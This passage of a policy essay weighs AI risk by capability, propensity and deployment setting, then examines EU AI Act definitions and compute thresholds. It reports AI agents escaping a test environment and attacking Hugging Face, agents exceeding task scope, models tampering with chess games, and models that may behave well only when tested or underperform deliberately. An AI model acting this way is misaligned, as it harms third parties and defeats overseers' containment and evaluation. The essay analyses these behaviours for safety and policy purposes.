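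The reason for concern affects which remedies can work. If the concern is misuse, the developer can give the model to people it trusts, as Anthropic did. Choosing trustworthy users helps much less if the model goes beyond its instructions, because it may do so for a hospital's security team as readily as for anyone else. Limiting the number of users reduces the number of opportunities, *O*, but doesn't change the propensity. To lower the propensity, the developer has to change the model or the prompt and software around it.

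Both decisions depended on what the model could do as well as what it tended to do. A model that tried to exceed its scope but was very bad at hacking would be a nuisance, and a company might well release it despite the flaw. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency mattered because it came from a line of models that could succeed in such attempts. If Anthropic had measured only propensity, it would have had little reason to withhold Mythos Preview from anyone.

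OpenAI soon returned to the market with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which by early December had been on general release for about two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI told the broadcaster that it had released the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk help with hacking and required an extra security check for wider access. Those measures address misuse, but they don't show how often the model exceeds its scope when an honest user gives it an ordinary task.

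### Whether propensities are too changeable to judge by

Even if both factors matter, one could argue for judging systems by capability alone because propensities change too easily. There is good evidence that they do change. In the chess experiment, adding a few words about Stockfish's strength made two models far more likely to interfere with the game. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software.

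Training can change what a system tends to do without anyone intending it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack and found that the agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the hacking tests. So a favourable result for last month's version may be weak evidence about this month's.

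Measured capabilities also change with the token allowance and the scaffolding. Capability and propensity tests differ in how much a tester can conclude from a reassuring result. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, and one unprompted attack shows that it will sometimes attack under some conditions. Both unwelcome findings are fairly secure. Reassuring findings are weaker, especially for propensity, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Capability tests have the same problem only if a model deliberately underperforms.

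The objection is strongest for misuse, where the attacker controls the prompt and may also control the weights. A developer can't rely on a model's good behaviour there, because the attacker can change it. For harm by the system's own action, the developer or an honest customer usually sets the conditions. A car's braking distance depends on its tyres and the road, so regulators test it with specified tyres on a specified road. A developer can likewise measure how often an agent exceeds its scope with the system prompt, tools and permissions it will have in use, and repeat the measurement whenever one of these changes. The Hugging Face agents illustrate the hardest case, because their conditions included the other agents on the message board, which nobody had planned for.

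A rule based only on capability would also ignore differences in propensity that can greatly affect how much harm a system does. Suppose two equally skilled agents each handle a million tasks a year, and every task offers a damaging shortcut. If one takes the shortcut once in 1,000 tasks and the other once in 100,000, the first causes about 1,000 incidents a year and the second about 10.

A developer who distrusts every measurement of propensity can still make a cautious estimate by setting P(*T* | *O*) to 1, which assumes that the system will take every harmful opportunity. The estimated harm from Stockfish is still practically nil, but the estimate would be alarming for an agent with Mythos Preview's skill and an open internet connection. The developer would then have to find good evidence about the agent's tendencies or limit what it can reach.

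## How much of the danger lies outside the system

Cutting off an agent's internet connection makes it less dangerous without changing its weights, skills or tendencies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue from observations like this one that most of what makes AI safe or unsafe lies in its surroundings.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should study AI's power rather than its intelligence if we want to know what it will do to the world. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Mythos Preview is highly capable but would have almost no power in a sealed container, whereas even a simple program has a good deal of power if it opens the gates of a dam when the water reaches a set level.

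Because of this distinction, they favour stopping capable systems from acquiring power, instead of relying on developers to make powerful systems well-behaved. They think this needs no scientific breakthrough. In a later restatement for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. Harm happens when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at many points after its development. They add that many limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

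Harm requires some power over the world, almost by definition, and much of that power clearly comes from outside the system. It is more doubtful that external limits hold as capability grows. Some do. A drug trial takes as long as patients take to respond, however capable the system that designed the drug. A software container is less dependable, because a system that can hack can gain power that nobody granted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct route to the internet at first, and they got one through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

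In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan says that "most tasks aren't like chess", where computers win because human calculation is limited. Medical research is limited instead by what people know so far. He may be right about most tasks, but finding software flaws is fairly similar to chess, because an agent can try an input, see at once whether the program crashed, and try again thousands of times.

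AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims, including that control is enough without alignment, which means making the system's own aims acceptable. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for the critics' view, because there was little to stop agents with harmful tendencies once the containment failed, but it doesn't show that better containment is impossible. Hugging Face also detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, which is the kind of outside defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

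### A modest system in an important role

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how local AI failures might grow into catastrophes. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how likely this is. They point out that a system with limited abilities can matter a great deal if many people use it or if it is used for a critical task, while a very able system may have little influence outside the setting where it runs.

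They write a system's effective power as a function of its capabilities, its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have delegated to it, its links with other systems, and the surrounding institutions and controls. They don't specify the function or assume that more of any factor always means more risk, since extra computing power, for example, might be used to check for errors.

Suppose a simple program sets 10 million drug doses a year across a thousand hospitals, and one dose in 200,000 is dangerously wrong, or 50 a year. A far more capable model kept in a container causes no dangerous doses as long as the container holds. The dosing program also has what an essay for O'Reilly calls risks of scale, because AI can do more things, and do them faster, than people could before. A faulty update could affect all thousand hospitals on the same day.

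Now suppose someone gives both systems a command line and an internet connection. The dosing program still only sets doses, but the other system may be able to attack the hospitals' networks. A system's present role is a better guide than its capability to the harm it is doing now, but capability is the better guide to how much worse things could get if that role changed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that roles change because operators extend a system's access and some systems may obtain more access themselves.

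### Whether safety is a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument a year earlier in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its central example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are on a web page. The malicious content is on the web page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

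They say the same of biological weapons, where most questions a would-be attacker asks are ordinary biology questions, and of disinformation, where someone can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong to produce whatever anyone does with them.

Hacking fits the argument well, because a defender who wants to prove that a flaw is serious may need the same working attack as a criminal. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that "the first steps of either exploiting or defending a network look exactly the same". He writes that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with commercial models from Western companies, the models' safeguards failed to distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked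 the work. The company ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead.

The argument is weaker when an agent causes harm by its own actions. A model that answers one question may lack the context it needs, but an agent often has much of it, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the address of the computer it is attacking. The July agents that knew they were out of bounds had the relevant context, so a change in the model might have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse.

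Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the claim about context that defences against misuse must lie *primarily* outside the model. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a program wrote the message. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* similarly argues that policy has to deal with the effects of misuse, because skilled attackers can use open models, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts that many safety measures belong outside the model but defends building some into it.

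O'Keefe's position is more accurate, because an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. Suppose a mail filter stops 90% of phishing emails and the model refuses 80% of requests to write them. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 2% of attempts get through. The benefit of the refusals disappears if attackers can easily switch to an open model that is just as good. The value of a refusal therefore depends on what else is available, which Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to call a fact about the surroundings.

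Engineers outside AI have long judged safety in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits, and calls this downstream safety. Safety work on frontier models is mostly upstream, meaning that testers ask what a model could do before anyone has chosen a use for it.

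Both the model and its setting need to be assessed. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the model alone does not determine the expected harm, but the setting alone does not determine it either. For Stockfish, the expected harm is close to zero in almost every setting. For Mythos Preview, it ranges from close to zero in a good container to very large on an open network with a criminal in charge. A hospital that buys one system for one job can assess the system for that job, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has no control over the setting and has to consider the worst settings that are at all likely.

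### One flaw, patched quickly, slowly or never

The effect of the setting is easiest to see if we hold the capability fixed. Suppose a tool finds a flaw on the first day anyone uses it, and an attacker then needs three days to build a working attack. Defenders who have the tool start on a repair, or patch, at once, while those without it learn of the flaw only when they notice the attacks, 30 days after the first one. From then on, a fast organisation needs 7 days to get the patch onto its machines and a slow one needs 90. Some machines never get it, perhaps because the manufacturer has gone out of business.

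The table gives the number of days on which an attacker could use the flaw.

| Time to patch | Only defenders have the tool | Both have it | Only attackers have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 4 | 37 |
| 90 days | 0 | 87 | 120 |
| Never | 0, until someone else finds the flaw | no end | no end |

The same ability to find flaws can leave an organisation anywhere from never exposed to permanently exposed, depending on who has the tool and how quickly the organisation fixes its flaws. If both attackers and defenders have the tool, an organisation that fixes flaws quickly is almost safe, but a slow one is not much better off than if only the attackers had it.

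*The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal gains for attackers and defenders do not cancel out. The middle column supports this. Before the tool existed, nobody knew about the flaw, so nobody could use it. Once both sides have the tool, the slow organisation is exposed for 87 days. According to the post, a defensive tool helps only people who have access to it, the right staff and enough time to respond. But the table leaves out a long-term benefit. Once everyone has patched the flaw, it is gone for good, and an attacker might otherwise have found it years later without any AI.

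Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first, was an attempt to keep the world in the left-hand column for a while. If defenders get the tool *h* days before attackers and need *p* days to patch, the exposure is

max(0, *p* − *h* − 3) days.

A 60-day head start cuts the slow organisation's exposure from 87 days to 27 and eliminates the fast one's, but it does not ultimately protect machines that never get a patch.

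Early results suggest that finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. By then it had reported 530 such flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic put the average time to a patch at two weeks, but that figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the slower repairs that were still unfinished.

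A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that, over the year, organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the gateways that let staff connect from home. The median time to fix them was 32 days. The NotPetya program spread widely in June 2017, 105 days after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw behind the leaked American attack tool, although stolen passwords also got it into machines that had the patch. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for slow users, since attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. So the zero for slow organisations in the left-hand column may last only until the patch comes out.

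Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish nonproliferation, keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, from resilience, making society better able to withstand it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Narayanan adds in his slides that it makes the shock more sudden when it fails. The patching example shows how the two approaches can work together. Anthropic withheld the model to gain time, which helped to the extent that people used it to patch. If nobody had patched, the delay would only have postponed the attacks, which is consistent with Narayanan's objection.

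### Marginal risk

Even a harmful tool may add little to the danger if attackers already have something equally good. The marginal risk of releasing a system is the extra risk compared with existing models and other technology:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging releases this way and cite a framework they developed with many other researchers. The group found that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding but substantial risk in making sexual images of people without their consent.

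Marginal risk can be negative. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a year with existing tools, and a new model would allow 30 more break-ins but would help defenders prevent 20. The marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year. If the model helped defenders prevent 50 instead, releasing it would reduce the total by 20.

A new fuzzer that is no better than the free ones has a marginal risk close to zero, even if criminals use fuzzers every day. The first good fuzzer had a higher marginal risk because attackers had nothing like it. The finding about flaw-finding covers only the models of 2024. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, so its marginal risk in building attacks was probably large when Anthropic announced it. Its marginal risk in finding flaws may have been smaller, if cheap models with good scaffolding can do some of the same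 work.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a measure when releases come one after another. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is 2%, and each of ten new models adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model made only a small difference, but the chance has risen to 12%. A developer can also argue that a rival will soon release an equally capable model, which makes its contribution look even smaller. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release decision, but somebody also has to track the total risk.

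### The test set-up and the hype

Two early interpretations of the Hugging Face incident focused mainly on the circumstances. Miranda Bogen told Mother Jones in July that the rhetoric was "very overblown". Headlines suggested that a model had run amok, but she saw "a particular contained experiment that was noted and caught". She added that companies get attention from policymakers when they talk about very advanced capabilities, though she would not guess at OpenAI's motives. She was also concerned that models already in wide use get much less testing.

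In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Kate Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, describes three explanations that people gave for the break-in. Enthusiasts said that OpenAI's models were very good. People worried about human extinction agreed and found it alarming. Many security professionals instead thought that OpenAI had been careless, and one, Dan Guido, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

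Klonick mostly sides with the security professionals. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise its products. In her reading, OpenAI described its own failure as proof of its models' power, and its help for the victim, which joined a programme for trusted users of OpenAI's defensive tools, was also a sale. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the break-in, and she grants that safety researchers had warned of such an event. But she writes that the models got out because "someone left the door open", and she thinks that talk of models too powerful to control leads legislators to the wrong remedies.

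Both wrote before the technical reports of August, which make "noted and caught" look too generous, because the victim caught the intruders, not OpenAI. The reports support Klonick on OpenAI's carelessness, but they also support the claim that the agents were very capable. That claim no longer rests on OpenAI's word alone, because outside investigators read many of the transcripts. A company can exploit an alarming event and still describe it correctly. Schneier takes this view in Foreign Policy, where he writes that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a publicity opportunity, but that the incident has real implications well beyond a single company.

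Klonick's door analogy leaves out what was behind the door. If OpenAI had run Stockfish in the same test environment, with the same safeguards off and the same software flaw, nothing would have happened. If it had run its agents in an environment with no way out, Hugging Face would have been safe too. The break-in required both the agents' skill and the weak containment, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each caused.

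The agents also had to exploit a flaw that nobody had known about, and an environment with such a flaw may be secure enough for an ordinary program. Whether containment is adequate depends on what it has to contain. Bogen makes much the same point when she explains that OpenAI tested its models without safeguards because measuring the underlying capabilities "informs how strong the safeguards need to be".

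Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what the people and institutions around them can control. They admit that the two have no common scale, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the comparison still helps to show how much care a developer should take. Suppose an escape would cost other people $100 million, and stronger isolation would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.1% a year. The isolation would prevent an expected loss of $900,000 a year and be worth buying at any annual price below that. It would be worth nothing for a chess program that could not escape anyway. Klonick wants independent auditors to examine how AI companies contain the systems they test, and those auditors would have to know what a system can do before they could judge whether its container was good enough.

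## Rules that classify systems by how they are built

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", which it defines mainly by how they produce their outputs. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions that can influence its surroundings. Continued learning after release is optional. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025.

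Whether a program meets the Act's definition depends almost entirely on the word "infers". A chess program runs by itself, has an objective and makes decisions, so it easily passes the other parts of the test. But recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accepts two families of techniques as inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have put into it.

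The Commission then lists four kinds of program that may fall outside the definition: aids to mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, very simple prediction (such as always forecasting the average), and "classical heuristics" (rules of thumb for finding good-enough answers). Its example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function, because such a program can judge positions without first learning from data. Shannon described this method in 1950. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also says that no list can classify systems automatically, and that each case depends on the system's "specific architecture and functionality".

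### Chess programs, fuzzers and language models under the EU definition

The Commission gives a hand-written chess search as an example of a system outside the definition. The reason for excluding it is less clear, because the Commission also includes "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI, and minimax is a search method.

Stockfish is harder to place. In 2020 its developers added the trained network that now scores positions. Until then it used a formula that people had written, and it already beat every human. The network learned from data, which suggests that Stockfish is now an AI system. A lawyer for the other side could point to the exclusion for optimisation, which covers programs that use machine learning to supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" to an established method. But the Commission limits that exclusion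 to learning that makes a calculation more efficient, as opposed to learning that changes how the system decides. Stockfish's network affects which move it picks, so the program is probably inside. (Even the old formula wasn't purely hand-written, because the developers had tuned its numbers by having versions of the program play each other.)

So two equally strong chess programs can be classified differently under the Act. If both are rated 3500, but people wrote one program's evaluation function and the other's came from training, only the second is likely to be an AI system. A weak program trained on a few hundred games might count as one too. In either case, the Act imposes no duties on developers of ordinary chess programs.

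A hacking tool can also fall outside the definition of an AI system. The Commission mentions trial and error as typical of classical heuristics, and a simple fuzzer works that way. Symbolic execution looks more like AI under the guidelines, because an equation solver draws conclusions from the conditions in the target program. Mayhem, which won DARPA's hacking contest partly by this method, is therefore more likely to count as an AI system than a random fuzzer. NotPetya followed rules that people had written in advance, so it would fall outside the definition, even though it caused more than $10 billion of damage.

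An agent running on a language model such as Mythos Preview is clearly an AI system under the Act, because the Commission gives learning to predict the next token as an example of machine learning. The Act covers the underlying models in a separate chapter.

| Program | Likely position under the guidelines | Could it help someone break into a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess search | Outside | No |
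| Stockfish with its trained network | Probably inside | No |
| Random fuzzer | Probably outside | Yes, with a skilled user |
| Flaw-finder using symbolic execution | Arguably inside | Yes, with a skilled user |
| NotPetya | Outside | Yes, largely by itself |
| Agent running on Mythos Preview | Inside | Yes |

The two right-hand columns are largely unrelated, so we can't infer whether a program is dangerous from whether it meets the definition. This isn't necessarily a defect in the law, since breaking into a company is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, and the AI Act also deals with other harms, such as discrimination.

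### What critics say about the guidelines

The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and criticism followed within days. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines contradict the Act. Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling, which ICCL takes to mean that any one of the three is enough. The Commission accepts that some optimisation methods can infer, but still excludes them as basic data processing.

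ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this bizarre, and it is right that a method's age doesn't show what the method is or does. The Commission also excludes systems that technically use machine learning but perform no better than a basic statistical rule. This is odd too, because it adds a performance test to a definition that is supposed to depend on inference.

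ICCL's most practical example is logistic regression, a simple formula that turns several facts about a person into a probability. The Commission mentions it among the excluded optimisation methods, but ICCL argues that it must be covered when an authority uses it to decide who gets public benefits. This case matters much more than the chess example because a bad formula could deprive thousands of people of money they need.

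*EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, by the law firm Linklaters, also criticizes the Commission's guidance. It says that AlphaFold is clearly an AI system and the old arcade game Frogger clearly isn't, but that no sharp line separates them. It calls the reference to logic-based approaches unhelpful because "all computer programs use logic". It also points out that the Commission excludes some weather models that contain machine learning, apparently because of their purpose.

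Linklaters nevertheless doubts that the vagueness matters much. The firm describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", meaning that its main duties are heavy but apply to only a few kinds of system, most of which will obviously be AI. The Commission also says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A program that meets the definition has duties only if it also meets other conditions. The vagueness is most likely to cause problems when a simple program is used for a serious purpose, as in ICCL's benefits example.

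### Schuett's alternative

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett had already argued in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised) that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. The paper sets out six requirements for a legal definition. A definition should cover everything that needs regulation and nothing else. It should also be precise, understandable and easy to apply with the information people normally have, and it should still work as technology advances.

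Schuett thinks existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements. Many definitions include game-playing programs because these programs pursue goals, although the programs clearly don't need regulation. A definition based on achieving goals would miss a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goal. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence depend on what intelligence is, which has long been disputed.

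Schuett proposes that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and then identify its causes. He sorts these into technical approach (how a system is made), application (what people use it for) and capability (what it can do). None is enough alone. A rule for all systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, would include harmless game-playing programs. A rule for everything that can physically move objects would treat industrial robots and vending machines alike. Schuett therefore prefers to combine the elements, as in a rule for police use of facial recognition (application) based on supervised learning (technical approach).

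The advice works well for the programs considered here. A rule covering trained systems that can write working attacks on real software would exclude Stockfish, because it can't write attacks, and a simple fuzzer, because nobody trained it. To decide whether the fuzzer should be excluded, the lawmaker has to say what the "trained" condition is for.

Schuett is too optimistic in saying that lawmakers can often define capabilities precisely because a system either has a given capability or doesn't. His examples include physically acting on the world and making decisions without a human. Those are close to affordances, and an inspector can usually check them by looking at the equipment. The ability to break into a company network is harder to check, since even AISI's ten simulated attacks left a wide range of possible success rates.

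The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act came close to Schuett's approach because it combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses. Schuett called the term "AI" in that draft an "empty shell". The techniques included search and optimisation methods, so a minimax chess program might have counted as AI. The final Act dropped the list and instead requires that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.

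Schuett expected that rules for very general systems would have to rely more on capability, because nobody knows which technique will produce such systems and they have no single application. But a developer can't test a system's capabilities before it exists. Several lawmakers have therefore turned to the amount of computation used in training, which is part of how a system is built, is known to the developer in advance, and roughly tracks capability.

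### Why laws count training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into setting a model's weights. For an ordinary language model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, a common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Running the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵.

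The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later training as well as the original run. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Some of its duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

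MIRI, which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training, gives the main reasons for setting thresholds by training computation in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate the computation before training begins, so it is less likely to exceed this kind of threshold by accident than one based on ability. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, by monitoring the specialised chips. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold leaves small projects unaffected. MIRI claims only that computation "roughly" tracks ability.

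Checking a hostile developer would be harder than checking an honest one. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training run. The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so someone would also have to track chip sales.

Any single compute threshold will look arbitrary. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, compares such thresholds to speed limits, which need a specific number even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the same group, recommends using them as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger a closer look at the model but would not establish that it is dangerous.

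The best compute threshold depends on what the rules require for each model above it. Suppose 200 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 40 of them also exceed 10²⁶. If each covered model needs only a $100,000 check, setting the threshold at 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ costs developers an extra $16 million in total. That could easily be worth paying to find one dangerous model among the additional 160. If the duties cost $5 million per model, the lower threshold costs an extra $800 million and is much harder to justify.

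The number of covered models also grows as computation gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), on which Schuett was the corresponding author, asked experts about 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, but disagreed about what role training computation should play.

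### Where the count goes wrong

Better training methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Soon after that, a model with the same abilities would fall below even the EU's line.

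In late 2026 Anthropic released information suggesting that this problem had already begun. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company said its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and in many cases "considerably less". An Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure included training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, and he thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

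If Nesov is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic and its most dangerous models. But some Claude models that Anthropic says pushed the frontier of capabilities would not count as frontier models under SB 53. backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored group might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model like Fable 5, if it originally took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would still take about 10²⁶ with the newest methods. In that case, a limit on computation would delay dangerous models, but for less time than its supporters had hoped.

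California's legislature considered a way around the problem in 2024. An early version of SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, also covered models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if their developers expected them to perform as well as a model trained with that amount in 2024. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how an amendment replaced this test with one that covered a model only if its training both used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computation. The original wording would have continued to cover capable models as training methods improved, but it required developers to predict a model's abilities, which the FLOP count was supposed to avoid. The replacement was easier to apply, but its coverage could shrink over time, because the same training run might cost $120 million one year and $80 million the next.

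Training computation also excludes the computation used to run a model, although models in McFadyen and colleagues' tests got better at hacking when they were allowed more tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. If a model with 100 billion weights uses 100 million tokens in an attack, the limit in AISI's simulated network, the attack takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/500,000 of the EU threshold. The computation that makes an attack succeed may therefore be tiny compared with the amount the law counts.

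Computation also improves a model more at some stages of training than at others. Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems to a correct answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that this training probably took less than 10% as much computation for OpenAI's o1 as the pretraining of GPT-4o. It greatly improved results, and developers were increasing the computation used for it roughly tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training keeps adding more ability per operation than pretraining does, Epoch AI expects that a model could fall well below a compute threshold while exceeding the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

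GPT-5 is the best-known example of a model that was probably trained with less computation than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because the company gained more from extra training of a smaller model. OpenAI's later figures fit this account. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all the company's progress in that period came from the stages after pretraining.

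Small models fall below compute thresholds. The smallest model that spotted the FreeBSD flaw for AISLE used 3.6 billion weights at a time. If such a model were trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Models for a single field can be smaller still. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

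The count still has some use despite these failures. Training with more computation makes models more capable, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a larger training run a likely cause of Mythos Preview's sudden improvement, though Anthropic mainly credited its researchers. The count also correctly ignores Stockfish. It is a reasonable way to find models that deserve a look, as long as regulators have some other way to reach a capable model below the line, because being below it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

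OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pretraining tries to reduce a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty over a sample of text. If the average is 0.69, the perplexity is *e*^0.69 ≈ 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better training method lowers perplexity even without extra computation. For that reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called it a much better measure than computation alone. But Mowshowitz objects that it measures only pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data and split text into tokens differently. The first objection applies to GPT-5.2, whose perplexity would not have reflected most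 of what made it better than GPT-4.

### Proposals to move the line

The thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California appear to have survived unchanged to December 2026, but both face pressure to change. A draft federal bill in the United States would classify models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later argued that the cost would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

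Sacks has a fair point about cost, especially if the duties are heavy. But a threshold near 10²⁷ would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's figures are right. A lawmaker who wants to spare small companies without missing capable models would do better to keep the threshold low and make the first duties cheap, or to add a separate test of developer size. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July, bases its full licensing scheme on revenue and AI spending, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*.

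California may gain the power to cap how much computing a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. Its governor recommended this in November, as Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, but none of the governor's recommendations had become law by early December. Such a cap would apply to how a company uses its chips, so it could cover work by a model of any size, including one trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

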